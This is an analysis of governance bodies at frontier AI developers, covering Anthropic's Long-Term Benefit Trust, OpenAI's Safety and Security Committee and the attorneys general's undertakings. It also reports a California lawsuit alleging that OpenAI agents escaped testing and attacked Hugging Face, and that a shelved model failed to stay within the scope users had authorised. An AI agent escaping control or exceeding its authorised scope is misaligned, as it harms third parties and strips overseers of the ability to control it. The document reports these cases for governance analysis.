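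The statute allows further rights by agreement, so each member should have a written contract that obliges the company to advance legal fees within a fixed number of days. The contract should define good faith by the review board's charter and should continue after the member leaves. Insurance prepaid for several years would protect members if the company became hostile or insolvent. The certificate can also limit directors' liability for careless mistakes, though not for disloyalty, and should extend that limit to review board members who exercise directors' powers.

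### Developers incorporated in Texas or Nevada

A developer can incorporate outside Delaware, and SpaceX, which bought xAI, is a Texas corporation. Texas and Nevada also give directors the power to manage the company, so the same obstacle exists there. In Nevada, the articles of incorporation, the equivalent of Delaware's certificate, can limit that power. Texas has traditionally required every shareholder to consent to an agreement that restricts directors. A contract that section 122(18) would allow in Delaware may therefore fail in Texas, and a special class of shares with voting rights looks safer in both states.

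Enforcement by shareholders is also harder in Nevada and Texas. Nevada normally makes directors liable for damages only if they committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Since 2025 Texas has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent, for suing on the company's behalf. At a developer worth $1 trillion, that minimum could be as high as $30 billion. A review board for a company incorporated in either state should have its own right to sue, so that it doesn't depend on shareholders to defend it.

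Delaware is under pressure to be more accommodating as companies leave. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thought the Moelis ruling and the approval of Musk's Tesla pay package might show that Delaware's judges were willing to give controlling shareholders more leeway, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits*.

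## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is probably the nearest thing to a review board at any frontier AI developer. But its trustees cannot veto a model release, an investment or a contract, because their special share only gives them the right to elect some of the company's directors. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trustees have been able to fill three of the seven board seats on their own, and a fourth only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

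### What the trustees can do

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest account of the original terms. They helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The Trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose mirrors Anthropic's own, which combines profit with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees therefore have to consider commercial success as well as safety.

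The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors through a special class of shares, Class T. There is now one Class T share. It has no financial value to the trustees, who vote it as a unit and cannot sell it, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on the prospectus. The trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The directors can, so trustees who wanted him removed would need a majority of directors to agree.

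The trustees also receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but the notice can be short. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post by a critic who had obtained the certificate from Delaware, Anthropic had to give five calendar days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. Delaware law usually lets the only holder of a class of shares act in writing without a meeting, so the trustees might be able to replace a director in five days, but they could hardly examine a merger.

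Under the 2023 terms, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. The first reason could limit what the trustees learn in a dispute over a large customer's contract. The second lets the company judge first whether answering a question is worth the expense. The right to resources is still valuable because the trustees could use it to ask for their own engineers or accountants.

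According to an Anthropic employee, the trustees also see safety reports before the company releases a model. This would give them a chance to object in time, but Anthropic does not have to wait for their answer after sending a report or a notice. When it announced the Trust, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on extreme events and to work through the company's leadership, for example by making sure that leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else.

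### Who fills the seven seats

Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026 and later amended, describes the present board. Press reports appear to disagree about how many of its directors the Trust appoints. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reported that the Trust appoints four of the seven. The Associated Press counted three directors elected by the Trust, three elected by other shareholders, and a seventh whom the Trust nominates but cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

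Anthropic describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board, which means at least four of seven, but the Trust can freely choose only three. The two counts are consistent if the seventh seat belongs to Class T.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can remove the director |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust | The Trust |
| One | The Trust nominates, and the nominating committee must consent | The Trust, if the nominating committee consents |
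| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1 per cent of the votes | The same shareholders |

The founders' votes come from another special share, Class F, which belongs to Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still at Anthropic has one vote in Founder LLC. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of them directs the share. Four people can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote. The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, so they would keep it even if they sold most of their shares. The Los Angeles Times reported that this power ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three.

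The nominating committee has a say over the seventh seat. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect a majority of the board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust's voting power thus allows a founder to help decide whether the Trust's fourth candidate may join the board.

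It is harder to establish which directors the Trust appointed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. The other six directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. Anthropic did not identify the four Trust appointees in the announcement, but three of them were Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, first thought the fourth was Liddell, then concluded that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. If he is right, the majority included one of the founders it was supposed to be independent of. The majority lasted five weeks, until Kreps left the board on 22 May.

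Anthropic has also set up a safety and risk committee of the board. At the time of the October filing, its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official. Neither comes from AI safety research, though Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which is relevant to judging whether a product is ready. Both are directors of Anthropic, so the committee, like other internal committees, is a weak check on the company's own conflicts of interest.

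### Counting the votes on a disputed release

Suppose the founders want to release a new model next week, the trustees think it needs two more months of tests, and the directors must decide. Suppose also that each director votes as the people who elected them would wish. This second assumption favors the Trust, because the directors it elects are free to disagree with the trustees.

If the three directors elected by shareholders vote for the release, as the founders want, and the Trust's three vote against it, the seventh director decides the outcome by four votes to three. That director needed both the Trust's nomination and the nominating committee's consent, and so is likely to be someone both sides found acceptable.

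If the seventh seat is empty, or its holder abstains, the vote is three to three. A tie defeats a motion, so it favours the founders if the company's officers may release a model unless the directors forbid it, and favours the Trust only if the release needs the directors' approval. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's certificate gave the chief executive a second vote in a tie, except on matters where he had a conflict of interest. If that clause is still in force, Dario Amodei could break the tie unless his interest in the release disqualified him. His shareholding alone probably would not disqualify him.

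The founders therefore need support from one of the four directors whom the Trust elects or nominates, while the Trust needs support from all four.

The trustees could respond to a defeat by removing any of their three directors who had voted for the release and appointing others. This would not help if all three had already voted against it, because the trustees cannot remove the seventh director without the nominating committee. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors have to go to the trouble of removing them, and may not be able to remove a majority. Finding replacements takes time, and the model could be on sale before the new directors had met.

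The same arithmetic applies to dismissing the chief executive and would apply to a bad contract, although the trustees would have more time to act if the contract had not yet taken effect.

### How the Trust can be changed or abolished

The lawyers who designed the Trust gave shareholders a way to override it. Under the 2023 terms, a sufficiently large majority of them could change it without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors call this a failsafe that protects investors against the trustees. The trustees could also agree on changes with the shareholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors, with the board.

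Under the certificate, holders of 75 per cent of the votes could override the trustees until November 2025, when the threshold rose to 85 per cent. A second route required separate majorities of the founders' shares, the earliest investors' shares and the other investors' voting shares. From November 2025 those majorities were 75, 50 and 75 per cent respectively. Changing the Trust's rights in the certificate also required the support of three quarters of the directors. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three the Trust was entitled to elect. This protection was weaker while the Trust left some of its seats unfilled.

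Since the share sale, dissolving the Trust has required the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counted in that vote, they could dissolve the Trust on their own. But Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both say the founders could override the Trust together with the employees. Anthropic's employees have their own class of shares, Class E, which votes only on limited matters, probably including the override.

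| | 2023 terms | Since the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Seats open to the Trust | One of five at first, three of five from November 2024 | Three of seven, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
| Override without the trustees | 75 per cent of votes, later 85 per cent, or separate majorities of founders and two groups of investors | All seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders |
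| Class T shares | A few, with very small financial rights | One, with no financial rights |

The new terms protect the Trust much better against outside investors. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a legal paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Investors can no longer do so if even one of the seven founders objects. On everything else, four founders are enough to direct the Class F share.

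The founders are now the main threat to the Trust. A review board exists partly to stop a company's leaders when they have talked themselves into a bad decision. Requiring unanimity gives little protection if all seven founders are convinced that a release is safe, or that a competitor will overtake them unless they hurry. They left OpenAI as a group and have stayed together for more than five years, so they probably think more alike than seven people chosen at random.

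Power should shift towards the Trust as the founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. After the Class F share expires, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share being acquired by someone with no commitment to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to The Standard, though that duty leaves them wide discretion.

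### Deals with insiders and suppliers

None of the Trust's known powers gives it a vote on related-party transactions. Nasdaq's rules require the audit committee, or another independent body of the board, to review such deals for conflicts of interest, even at controlled companies. If a founder asked Anthropic to invest in a business he partly owned, as Altman reportedly did with Helion, independent directors would have to review the proposal. The trustees could ask for the file and might receive advance notice if the deal was large enough to change the company. If they disliked the result, they could replace up to three directors.

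Suppliers that have invested in Anthropic present a larger problem. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon $110 billion and Google $114.5 billion for computing, as part of roughly $500 billion in commitments it cannot cancel. Both are also major investors. Anthropic created Class N shares, which have no general voting rights, mainly for strategic business partners.

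Nasdaq requires a review only of deals that fall under Item 404, whose 5 per cent threshold for shareholders applies to voting shares. A supplier that held only non-voting Class N shares would probably not meet that threshold, however much of Anthropic it owned. The audit committee could still examine the supplier's contracts, but the related-party rule would not require it to. Denying a supplier votes sensibly reduces its influence over Anthropic, but it also makes an automatic review of its contracts less likely.

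### The argument over whether the Trust is powerless

Anthropic justified the Trust by arguing that becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue such a corporation's directors, who are often paid partly in shares. Anthropic argued that all these mechanisms lead directors to favour shareholders' financial interests, and that this does most harm when a company's products could seriously affect people who never dealt with it. The Trust adds a shareholder with a different aim. Its trustees have no money at stake, so a rising share price gives them no reason to approve of a rushed release.

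The designers also wanted to be able to correct mistakes. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. The company gave the trustees seats gradually and raised the override threshold as it gained experience. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

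The failsafe reassures investors but also weakens the company's commitment, and critics concentrated on it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, asked whether the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement, which governs the trustees, or the majorities needed to override the Trust, so outsiders could not tell whether one or two large investors could abolish the Trust. He was also suspicious of a provision that lets the company and certain long-standing shareholders enforce the Trust Agreement.

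Part of this criticism looked weaker after the certificate became available. Stein-Perlman tentatively judged the override threshold reasonable, and someone independent of Anthropic told him that the enforcement provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. But the right to enforce belongs to the company and its shareholders, who are more likely to sue trustees for being too strict than too lenient. Employees and the public, who might complain about leniency, have no such right under the terms that Morley and his co-authors describe.

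The prospectus disclosed how many seats the Trust can fill, how many votes the founders have, and what it takes to dissolve the Trust. Calling the Trust "powerless" is too strong, since three directors who owe their seats to people without a financial stake can demand information, argue and vote. But the disclosures also confirm the critics' main suspicion, that the Trust could not force a decision on people determined to resist it. The Los Angeles Times found it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and the Trust's directors tried to change course.

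Tallarita told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months, the founders and employees could ally against them and neutralise their control rights. Both groups have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's holding is worth more than $20 billion, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees own an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. Tallarita also expects private investors to press the company whenever a safety decision lowers the share price.

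The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive, though each would still keep more than $4 billion. At the stock market listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The founders would probably not dissolve the Trust over a two-month delay, because doing so would be slow and public and would damage the reputation for safety on which Anthropic has built its business. They also may not need to, because they can win the vote on the release if one of the other four directors agrees with them. The power to dissolve the Trust is more likely to matter as a threat that makes trustees reluctant to oppose the founders.

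Critics can also point to the trustees' one-year terms, compared with 14 years for a Federal Reserve governor. Under the 2023 rules, the trustees choose their own successors, so the short terms are less dangerous than they would be if Anthropic could drop a trustee on its own. However, the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments, and an isolated trustee could be gone within a year. A longer term would make it easier to hold an unpopular position.

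Turnover has been high. Anthropic's board chose five trustees in 2023, and by mid-2026 only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained. Kingston counted three trustees at that point, the other two being Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. No comparable specialist has replaced him. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the Trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Bernanke is well qualified to judge a financial deal, but trustees who want to challenge a safety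 report will probably need outside help, perhaps from the METR staff now working inside Anthropic.

### What the Trust has done so far

The trustees have been slow to use their power to elect directors. They appointed their first director, Kreps, in May 2024, although Stein-Perlman understood that they had planned to elect one in September 2023. They became entitled to elect three of the five directors in November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce a Trust-appointed majority until April 2026. The reasons for the delays are not public. Good candidates may have been hard to find, or the trustees may have been content with the board as it was.

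No public account describes a decision by Anthropic that the trustees changed. Their advice is private, and they don't publish their reasons, which Yoshino and Lemos would want a review board to do, so they may have had influence that nobody outside has seen. A company may also write a safety report more carefully if it knows its trustees will read it. But outsiders can't tell whether the Trust improves decisions or agrees with whatever the founders propose.

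The closest thing to an example is Claude Mythos, a model that proved very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic limited it to selected partners, and in June it publicly released a related model, Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders helped them delay the release. That is evidence that the Trust did not prevent caution, but because the founders wanted the delay anyway, we cannot tell whether the trustees could have obtained one against their wishes. Gadinis added that Anthropic made the decision when it felt it was ahead of its competitors.

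## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. But every committee member is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. There is no public record of the committee stopping a release that management wanted.

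### How an advisory committee gained a veto

OpenAI's board set up the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive. According to OpenAI (2024), it would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, with the first set due in 90 days. Bret Taylor chaired it, and its members included Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, who was therefore helping to review the safety of projects he ran. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

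That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 the group became an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman left the group. The committee was independent of management, but its members were still OpenAI directors. The board defined the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which is still the basis for them.

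### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The committee's current position comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control after the two pressed it to. Jennings hired her own lawyers and financial adviser, and announced more than a year after opening the review that she would not object to the restructuring.

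This is one of the clearest cases of outsiders changing a major decision at a frontier developer before the company carried it out. Jennings had leverage because OpenAI was reorganising a charity, and her office represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In her press release, she gives her office much of the credit, but campaigners and Musk's lawsuit were also putting pressure on OpenAI. The review ended with the restructuring, so OpenAI does not have to ask either attorney general before it releases a model.

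The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, sets out OpenAI's promises in the most detail. In the department's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety and used charitable assets for their intended purpose. The table lists the promises relevant to review before OpenAI acts. The last column is partly inferred, because neither state's text assigns an enforcer to each promise.

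| Subject | What OpenAI promised | State | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit it | Both | The attorneys general; the Foundation, under a contract with the company |
| Directors' duty | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Both | The attorneys general; probably shareholders, including the Foundation |
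| Committee chair | Sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may observe all the company's board meetings | Both | The attorneys general |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, are off the company's board | Both | The attorneys general |
| Independent majority | Most of the company's directors have no compromising tie, in the judgement of the company's board | California | California's attorney general |
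| Foundation's consent | Needed to change the company's mission, sell the company or its material assets, or create shares that vote for directors | California | The Foundation; California's attorney general |
| Notice of structural changes | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker appointment rights | California; Delaware requires notice of significant governance changes | The attorney general concerned |
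| Notice about the committee | Advance notice of any material change to its authority, with no fixed period | California | California's attorney general |

The committee can issue a refusal without showing that OpenAI has broken its own safety policy, so the company could not avoid one by relaxing the policy first.

It is less clear how the power works in practice. The memorandum provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that a major model stays unreleased until the committee votes for it, or that releases go ahead unless the committee steps in. The second arrangement is much weaker if the members are busy or badly informed. The memorandum sets no deadline for a decision and no rule for what happens without one. The contract may do so, but OpenAI has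 to give it to the attorney general and does not have to publish it.

The rule on directors' duties directly addresses institutional conflicts. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation prohibits its directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide a safety question, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may do. The rule also covers everything the committee's members do in that role, so the committee can probably make the rule apply to a disputed matter by taking the matter up. Not for Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original restructuring plan, called the rule a "critical foundational requirement".

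The rule will be hard to enforce because directors can usually find a safety argument for what they want to do commercially. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) noted that OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A director who wants a model released before a share sale could sincerely give that reason, and it would be hard to prove in court that money had influenced the vote.

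### How the promises could be enforced or withdrawn

The California memorandum is an agreement between the attorney general and OpenAI, not a court order, and it specifies no penalties. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum gives no rights to employees, the public, or the committee's own members.

If the company released a model that the committee had refused to approve, the Foundation could sue under its contract or replace the company's directors. But most of the people deciding whether to do so would be those same directors.

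The Foundation's board could also weaken the committee. The memorandum commits OpenAI to the committee powers set out in the 2024 resolution, but it also provides for material changes to them. OpenAI would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of a material change, but the attorney general has no express right to refuse it. The attorney general could argue in court that a serious cut to the committee's powers broke OpenAI's commitment, though OpenAI would reply that the memorandum allows changes after notice. The memorandum also doesn't give committee members fixed terms or protect them from removal.

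A larger override is also possible, because the Foundation's board can decide to give up the special class of shares through which the Foundation controls the company. Several of the Foundation's rights last only as long as it holds these shares, which are called Class N but are unrelated to Anthropic's shares of that name. Before the Foundation consented to a change of control, California's attorney general would have 21 days to examine the plan and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The 21 days start only when the notice includes all the material facts, so OpenAI could not use up the time by sending an incomplete notice.

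Both texts describe the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. It is therefore unclear whether other shareholders can also dismiss a director who supports the committee.

### How far the members are outsiders

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. The committee's members come from these 11, so any member other than Kolter or Christiano is also a director of the company, and a committee of five would have a majority of company directors.

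On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to its board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the Foundation's announcement describes him as a non-voting observer at the company. A full seat on the company's board would have disqualified him as the second separate director.

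He was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for that second director. The *Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement but calls this the bare minimum. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, so read literally, it required a sitting director to leave the company's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. Delaware's version asks only for two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano clearly satisfies it.

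Christiano is well qualified to question a safety report. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He remains an adviser there but will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusals address his conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with the evaluations he knows best.

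Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

Kolter has the right to observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. This should make it harder for management to tell the directors and the safety committee different things, but it doesn't help with information that management hasn't given the directors either.

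The nine directors who sit on both boards have to switch between two duties. As company directors, they can consider revenue when they approve a budget, but not when they decide whether a model is safe. The memorandum requires annual training on this distinction, which the company's chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. A company employee therefore helps teach the directors when to put the nonprofit's mission first.

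Therefore, no member is the kind of outsider that a review board requires. Kolter and Christiano can challenge their colleagues, and Kolter, as chair, can probably shape the agenda, but the documents do not give them a veto of their own.

### Conflicts of interest outside its remit

The committee's remit covers the safety and security of model development and deployment. It can therefore address the most dangerous kind of institutional conflict, the kind that leads to a rushed release, but it cannot address an executive's private stake in a supplier unless the deal itself affects safety.

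The company's side of the organisation handles personal conflicts of interest. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and an audit and risk committee of only independent directors, but it does not specify who applies the policies. The audit and risk committee probably does, since OpenAI gave its audit committee that job after Altman's return. The company's board decides whether its own members are independent, so insiders have some influence over who reviews them.

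The Foundation's consent rights do not fill this gap, because they cover a sale of OpenAI's material assets but not an investment by OpenAI in another business. The $500 million Helion proposal would therefore not have needed the Foundation's approval under that right. A computing contract with Microsoft or Amazon would not need it either, however much the price favoured the supplier.

### Whether anyone has used or changed the undertakings

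No change to the undertakings has become public in connection with OpenAI's planned share sale. The company was still "technically under the control of a nonprofit" when it filed its draft papers in June 2026, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" but did not identify them (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). Because the draft is confidential, outsiders cannot check whether it proposes a different role for the Foundation or the committee.

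OpenAI could go public without notice to California's attorney general by selling shares that carry no vote for directors and leaving the Foundation's rights unchanged. If the new shares did carry a vote for directors, the Foundation would have to approve them, and it would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice if the change reduced its sole right to appoint directors. The public filing should therefore be a good test of the undertakings.

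State officials have meanwhile used other powers against OpenAI. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general began investigating the company's record on user safety, data practices and child protection days after the June filing. That investigation is not about the committee, but California's own lawsuit is more closely related to it.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to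 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that these were incidents the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The two claims come under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not under the memorandum. Bonta may have chosen them partly for their remedies. The state is asking for injunctions, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A suit under the memorandum would probably have led to an argument about whether the committee had the powers OpenAI promised, and the committee could have had those powers but failed to use them.

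According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

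The case still raises a serious question about the committee. Its remit covers development as well as release, so it included testing experimental models. Yet if management did not know that hundreds of agents were attacking another company, the committee could hardly have known either.

There is no public record of what the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. If members saw them and accepted management's assurances, they showed poor judgement. If nobody told them, OpenAI needs better reporting lines to the committee. The committee receives the complete findings of Transluce's embedded assessors, which should give it at least one source that does not report to Altman.

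The complaint also suggests limits to how much the memorandum can help regulators. OpenAI promised California timely information about its operations and quarterly meetings with senior staff. Yet Bonta's office says it had to issue subpoenas, and that OpenAI answered with public material and redacted descriptions of a few incidents. OpenAI presents itself as cooperative, but its promise did not prevent a dispute over what it had to hand over.

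The lawsuit might also discourage committee members from putting criticism in writing. The Foundation is a defendant, so a written finding by its own committee that testing had been unsafe could become evidence against it. The complaint already uses the phrase "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which Christiano also used, and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees.

### Who decided on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

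OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that could have shown whether the committee works. One was the staged release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety policy. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this rating and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

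Two days later OpenAI began giving a limited set of organisations access to the model, and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users afterwards. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The committee has the power to require restrictions like these, but a cautious management could also have chosen them, if only to avoid a disaster shortly after Hugging Face. The published accounts do not show whether the committee approved the plan, changed it, or only heard about it. Christiano joined six days after the release began, so he had no vote on how it started.

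The other decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Giving up a planned release is a sacrifice, so the decision is evidence of caution at OpenAI. But the press reports attribute it to the company and don't name the committee.

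The shelving would be strong evidence that the committee works if management had recommended release and the committee had refused. It would be weaker but still useful evidence if management withdrew the model because it expected a refusal. If the engineers and executives were already convinced the model was unsafe, the committee may have made no difference. This last possibility is quite plausible, because OpenAI had just been through an attack by its own agents and was facing investigations.

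The record therefore does not support citing GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that the committee works, or concluding from the committee's silence that it does nothing. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the date of the committee's review, management's recommendation and the committee's decision, without disclosing how the model works.

### What happened when the board used its power in 2023

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. One possible exception came in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors exercised their legal right to dismiss Altman.

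OpenAI's directors took Altman back within five days of dismissing him, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. If those employees had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. No court overruled the board and nobody had to change its powers, yet all but one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman gave up their seats.

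The dismissal and reappointment also started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The attempt to use the nonprofit's strongest power thus led to a plan that would have ended its control of the business had the attorneys general not intervened.

Holding back a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees could keep their jobs, investors could wait, and some of the safety staff would probably support the committee. The 2023 directors were hard to defend because they gave only a vague public explanation. A committee that published specific test results would have a better chance of holding its position. The committee would be most vulnerable if a refusal threatened a funding round or a share sale, because employees and investors would then have the same financial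 reason to oppose it.

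## What outside boards have changed at technology companies

Technology companies had outside boards before the bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI existed, and two of those boards have left detailed public records. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, used to consult an AI ethics board before it built new products, but could ignore its advice. Google dissolved an advisory council in 2019 before it met. DeepMind, the AI company Google bought in 2014, tried for years to become legally independent of its owner but failed.

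Outsiders in these cases had no power to stop a product or a deal before the company went ahead, so the cases are only indirect evidence about a review board with that power.

| Case | Board's power | Timing | What the board decided | What the company did | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, individual posts | Binding | After Meta's own decision | More than 200 rulings | Complied | A company will obey outsiders on small, reversible matters |
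| Meta, recommendations | Advisory, but Meta must reply | Mostly after | More than 300 recommendations | Adopted about 75 per cent at least partly, by the board's count | Some influence, of uncertain size |
| Axon, face recognition | Advisory | Before there was a product | Keep it off body cameras | Agreed in 2019, began a field trial in 2025 | Advice may delay a product that is not yet close to sale |
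| Axon, Taser drone | Advisory | Before a pilot | Eight to four against | Announced a larger project, then paused it | A company can ignore advice, though publicity may slow it down |
| Google's council | Advisory | Never met | Nothing | Dissolved it after nine days | A dispute over members can end a board |
| DeepMind | An ethics board, then a bid for independence | Meant to be before | Nothing public | Google ended the talks in 2021 | An owner has little reason to give up control it has bought |

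### Meta's Oversight Board and its rulings on posts

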